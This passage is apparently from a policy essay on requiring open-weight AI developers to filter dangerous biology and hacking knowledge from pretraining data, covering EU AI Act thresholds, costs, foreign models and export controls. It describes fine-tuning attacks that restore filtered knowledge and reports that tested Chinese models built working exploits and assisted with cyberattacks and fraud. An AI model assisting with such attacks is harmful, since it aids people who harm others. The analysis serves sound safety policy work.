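Few organisations pretrain large models. In an article on the EU's 2025 guidelines, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, and another 126 that might have been. By comparison, people have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The guidelines treat 10²³ calculations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Training a model to that level would cost about $147,000 at the H100 price above, and the *Deep Ignorance* models used only a third as much computation.

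A firm that adapts a model cannot filter the original training data, so it matters when the law holds that firm responsible as the model's developer. The AI Act calls the responsible party the "provider". The Commission considers a firm that modifies someone else's model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

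Very few firms come close to this level. Passing it with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about $1.6 million in computing. Fine-tuning the model on a few thousand legal documents would cost a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

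If the firm doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, the limit becomes 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk, which would cost about $4.9 million, and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model, which would cost about $49,000. A small firm could therefore pass the limit sooner because the original developer didn't disclose how much computation it used. But the firm can usually estimate this, since most developers of open-weight models publish the number of parameters and the size of the training data.

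Once a firm becomes a provider, its duties cover only its own changes. It has to document them, summarise the data it added and respect copyright in that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The firm must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties of testing the model and reducing its risks.

This arrangement is good for small firms but poorly suited to a rule about dangerous knowledge. Because computation rises in proportion to the number of training tokens, a firm would have to train a *Deep Ignorance* model further on about 183 billion tokens to use a third of the original computation. The longest attack on those models used 300 million tokens, about 600 times fewer. A firm could therefore teach a filtered model virology, publish the result and remain far below the limit.

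The Commission could still argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, because computation is only an indicative criterion. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that the guidelines don't say whether a series of smaller modifications counts towards the limit. A rule on pretraining should therefore use the subject of the added data, not the amount of computation, to determine which modified models need a new tampering test.

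Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a European firm as a model's provider if the firm builds the model into a product even though the model's developer, based outside the EU, clearly forbids its use there. A duty to filter pretraining data would therefore make a small firm in this position responsible for choices it did not make and probably could not discover. The firm should be able to comply by showing that the model passes the tampering test.

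### Universities and non-profit groups

Some small organisations pretrain their own models. EleutherAI does so with donated or rented computers. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre built Apertus. These groups have far less money than Meta or Alibaba. Outside researchers depend on them for models whose whole training they can examine.

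A requirement to filter every published model would damage the research that supports filtering. To measure the effect of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues also had to train a model on unfiltered data, and they published both models so that others could check and extend the work. The unfiltered model contained less knowledge about risky biology than ordinary models of its size, so there was no safety reason to withhold it. The law should exempt such models through a size threshold, or let researchers publish an unfiltered model after showing that it adds nothing to what is already available.

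When several groups build a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, and so as responsible for compliance. The coordinator could be a small non-profit that organised volunteers. Going by the figures in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), an organisation with almost no income faces the same €15 million maximum fine as a company with a turnover of €500 million. The Commission would be unlikely to fine a university that much for an honest mistake, but the university's lawyers might still advise against publishing. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision of how the Act takes effect, simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE.

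### Whether a rule would favour large companies

Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales. If labelling, testing and legal advice cost $300,000, that would be more than six times the cost of training the *Deep Ignorance* model, but about half a percent of the cost of training one like Llama 3.1. The largest companies also have their own filters and staff who deal with regulators. A small laboratory might stop pretraining and build on a large company's model instead, which would leave fewer independent developers.

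The usual reply is that compliance is cheap compared with a developer's other expenses. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest version of the Act then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate did not cover filtering or tampering tests. For each of the three larger models in the table above, which fall within the same range of computation, filtering would add less than 0.1 percent to the cost of training, going by the number of calculations. At the slow speed, it would add between 0.4 and 4.7 percent.

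The reply is convincing about direct costs as long as the rule exempts small models, but it doesn't address competition from closed models. If only open-weight developers had to remove virology knowledge from their models, biologists who needed it would have a reason to pay for a closed model that still had it, and most companies selling closed models are large. Vetted versions would help open-weight developers keep some of these customers. A regulator could also require closed developers to restrict the same knowledge to approved users, so that they bore a similar cost.

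Shared tools would reduce the fixed costs. About 70 percent of the computation for the *Deep Ignorance* filter went into building it, and O'Brien and colleagues published their code, so the next developer can skip much of that work. A public body such as AISI could maintain the word lists and classifiers, pay for labelled examples in more languages and measure how much the filters miss. But shared filters would miss the same material for every model, so developers should be free to add their own.

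Someone could also filter a public dataset once for everybody. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their data from a collection that others had already cleaned and deduplicated, and many small developers start the same way. Filtering 15 trillion tokens at the slow speed would cost $232,000, or less than $12,000 each if twenty developers split the cost. However, anyone with both the original and the filtered collection could compare them and extract the removed documents. With the strong *Deep Ignorance* filter, most of these would be harmless. A more precise filter would be better for biologists, but it would also help an attacker, because it would remove fewer documents and a larger share of them would be dangerous.

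Governments could also pay for tests. Testing fifty small models a year at $18,000 each would cost $900,000. Some of this work already runs on public computers, such as Isambard, the British research cluster where O'Brien and colleagues ran their tampering experiments. Grants of computing time would help most when a filter fails, because a failure that a large company can absorb might end a university project.

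A size threshold is the simplest protection for smaller developers, but it needs regular revision. The EU's limit for systemic risk, 10²⁵ calculations, takes about $15 million of computing to reach at the November price. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers developers with ever smaller budgets. Raising the limit in line with computing prices would protect them, but developers also learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a model below the new limit could be more dangerous than one above the old limit. The regulator would have to test some models just below the limit before each increase.

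## Models from other countries and models already released

A country can set conditions for the models its own companies publish, but its residents can download models from anywhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The same objection applies to a rule on pretraining, and it is largely right about a purely American rule in December 2026.

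### When filtering one model reduces the risk

Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the most useful model they can get. Filtering a model makes that person worse off only if they would otherwise have chosen it. Let U be how useful the model would be without a filter, F how useful it is with one, and A how useful the best alternative is, all measured after tampering. The filter then reduces the help available by

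max(U, A) − max(F, A)

If A is at least as large as U, the reduction is zero no matter how good the filter is. If A lies between F and U, the reduction is U − A, and a stronger filter would not increase it.

Suppose an American company publishes a model in January. The model scores 35 on a test of help with biological weapons with a filter, and would have scored 60 without one. The best unfiltered model already online scores 50. In May, a foreign developer publishes an unfiltered model that scores 58, and in September it publishes another that scores 66.

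| Month | Best model available without the rule | Best model available with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| May | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| September | 66 | 66 | 0 |

The filter lowered the model's score by 25 points, but the best score available to the malicious user fell by only 10 points for four months and by 2 for the next four. If the American company published a better model in September, the rule would have an effect for a few more months. A rule therefore helps most when it covers whichever developer is ahead.

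By Raschka's count, American open-weight models currently trail Chinese ones by about three months. That count is based on general scores, which don't show which model has the most knowledge of dangerous biology. The best model for a particular person also depends on their hardware. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. Z.AI benefits from this view, and people can rent computing power. But for someone limited to a home computer, a small American model might well be the most useful.

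A delay of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. Defenders can repair a lot of software in four months, but new vaccines usually take much longer. Unfortunately, filtering seems to work better against biological weapons, where a short delay helps less, than against hacking.

### Unfiltered models that are already public

Unfiltered models that people have already downloaded set a minimum value for A. If these models never improved, new models would gradually surpass them, and the rule would become more valuable each year.

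People can improve old models, however. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the company's own tests, its score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking hardened software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. A duty that applied only before pretraining would not have covered GLM-5.3. A model's ability in biology may be harder to improve this way, because a computer can check whether a software attack worked but not whether a laboratory procedure would.

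The tampering test could cover some of these improved models, including American adaptations of Chinese ones. If an American company had to pass the test before publishing an adaptation, it would look for a base model trained on well-filtered data, and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to supply one.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts the Chinese share of downloads on Hugging Face at 17.1 percent and the American share at 15.8 percent. It adds that closed models still accounted for 80 percent of usage measured in tokens.

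Governments use Chinese models too. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's compilers under the name consensusdrift, counts 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both, so 23 depend at least partly on pretraining data that someone else chose.

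### What American tests of Chinese models found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed public test of a recent Chinese model. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

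The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks, for which the evaluators stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. According to CNAS (2026), when CAISI asked an earlier model from DeepSeek to assist with cyberattacks and internet fraud, it did so every time.

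These results are a good reason to distrust the safeguards on Chinese models, but they show little about pretraining. CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also left the model's refusal training in place. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. The model clearly contains a lot of scientific knowledge, but these tests don't show how much of it is dangerous.

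That missing figure is A in the formula above. To know whether its rule would reduce risk, a government needs to measure what the best foreign models can do in biology after tampering. CAISI could run such a test without Z.AI's help, because it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners would get access under a tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

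The caution seems justified. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only in April. The two organisations tested under different conditions, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It points out that Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 percent on the test, well below GLM-5.3, so its failure is weak evidence about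 what GLM-5.3 can do.

The two weeks gave Z.AI's partners some time to find and fix flaws. The company did not disclose the data it used to train GLM-5.3.

### Whether to compete, restrict or share

Simon Hedlin wants the United States to compete by publishing better and safer open models. Under his plan, the government would promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for models that met specified criteria for performance and safety. Agencies would favour secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers would sell other American companies the right to train on their models' answers. The United States would also share new safety methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

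This plan could draw ordinary users away from poorly protected models. Unless Chinese developers also adopted the new methods, it would do less about malicious users, who could still download the most dangerous model available. It could increase the danger if the subsidised models kept dangerous knowledge and became the most capable open models. The payment criteria should therefore include a tampering limit.

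The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading American companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that Chinese models succeed largely because they are cheap, since any company with servers can offer them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

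A schedule would suit a pretraining rule because developers would know before training that they would have to publish something. But a company that trained its best closed model on unfiltered data could not publish the same weights a year later. It would have to train a separate filtered model or build the first one with removable modules, and the trade would need to account for that expense.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where the danger is harder to see. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Gomes expects less of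 this displacement where governments pair restrictions with subsidised access to monitored services, but prefers to leave weights open and build controls into the chips that run them.

These cases show people evading bans on things they wanted badly, as some OxyContin users did when they turned to heroin. The cases are less relevant to a model that lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject, because most users would never notice the gap and have no reason to switch to another model. Gomes's argument is more persuasive against a general ban on open weights. Controls built into chips would also take years to have much effect, because people could keep using the chips they already own.

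CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that most national AI projects rely heavily on foreign technology, mostly American, and that for most economies sovereignty means managing this dependence, not ending it. Chinese open models are one of the few alternatives. Countries can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they have no claim on the next version. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written by Vivek Chilukuri in October 2026, treats new Chinese export controls as a sign that this alternative may not last.

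Filtering also burdens countries that depend on foreign models more than others. A public-health laboratory in a country with no advanced models of its own might need the virology knowledge that a filter removed, and might not qualify for the version the developer offers to vetted users. An agreement between countries that export models should give such laboratories a way to apply for that version.

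### Procurement

Governments can refuse to buy models that fail a tampering test or to let their contractors use them. This requires no new power over foreign companies, and it gives developers that want the business a reason to filter their training data. The 23 government projects built at least partly on existing open models suggest that public buyers outside the United States could also have some influence if they asked for the same test.

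But procurement rules affect customers who were never going to build a weapon. They help only if enough buyers insist that developers change the model they publish for everyone.

### Duties on hosting platforms

Most people download foreign models through a few websites, and even CAISI got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. A government with authority over a platform could bar it from distributing the most capable models, wherever their developers were based, until they had passed a tampering test. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so the rule would have to apply only to a short list of models kept by the regulator.

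A second group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI, runs open models on its own servers and sells access. These companies can check requests and ban customers, just as the provider of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, so checks by these companies would cover a good deal of its use.

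Neither duty would stop a determined group, whose members could get the file from a Chinese platform or from someone with a private copy, then rent computing power to run it themselves. A download ban in the United States would also raise the same free-speech questions as a licence. Duties on hosts are still the most practical way for one country to make foreign models harder for casual misusers to get.

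### Export controls

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so American ones cannot keep Chinese models out. They are also hard to apply to published weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department has since lifted the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A developer that puts weights online knows even less about who receives them, so the same requirement would amount to a ban on publishing them.

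An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew it before it took effect. Chip controls might slow Chinese developers, but Lawfare notes that the gap between the United States and China narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions.

China's own controls could matter more. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse by systems that can write malicious software on their own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt already public technology and access through apps and APIs, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026),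 in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

Observers disagree about whether China will keep allowing open releases. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is only making clear that it could stop the releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government has strong reasons to allow releases. Cheung and Wang explain that open models help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products, win China influence in poorer countries, and partly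 make up for its shortage of computing power.

Some Chinese scholars want a rule much closer to the one considered here. Huang Li would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing would require a security assessment for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones closed. If Beijing adopted either proposal, the best foreign alternative would improve more slowly, and an American or European rule would have more effect.

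### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, so the AI Office could ask Moonshot for the same tampering test results it could ask of Mistral. Because pretraining is expensive, a company that had to filter its data for Europe would probably publish the same filtered model everywhere. Refusal training costs little enough that a company could vary it by country.

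A developer could avoid the duty by excluding Europe in its licence, or by training a second version that includes the documents left out of the first and publishing it elsewhere. Whether it would do so depends largely on how much it wants foreign customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, has said that the company publishes its weights partly because American customers "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese firm. A company that publishes weights to win Western customers could lose those customers if regulators tell them not to use the weights.

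### An agreement between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Neither government has committed to filtering training data, but both have an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. Chinese official guidance has recommended excluding data on such weapons from training, and Z.AI helped write a framework that recommends filtering. Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open models, because their commitments would be comparable. Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry.

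Open weights make such an agreement unusually easy to check. Each government could download the other side's models and run the agreed tampering test. It would discover a violation only after a model's release, but it could respond before the next one. The two sides would have to agree on which subjects to test and on a pass mark.

The agreement should probably cover only biological and chemical weapons at first, because both governments want hacking tools for their own use. It also would not cover models that a state trains in secret for its army, and Anthropic suggests these may be the most dangerous models.
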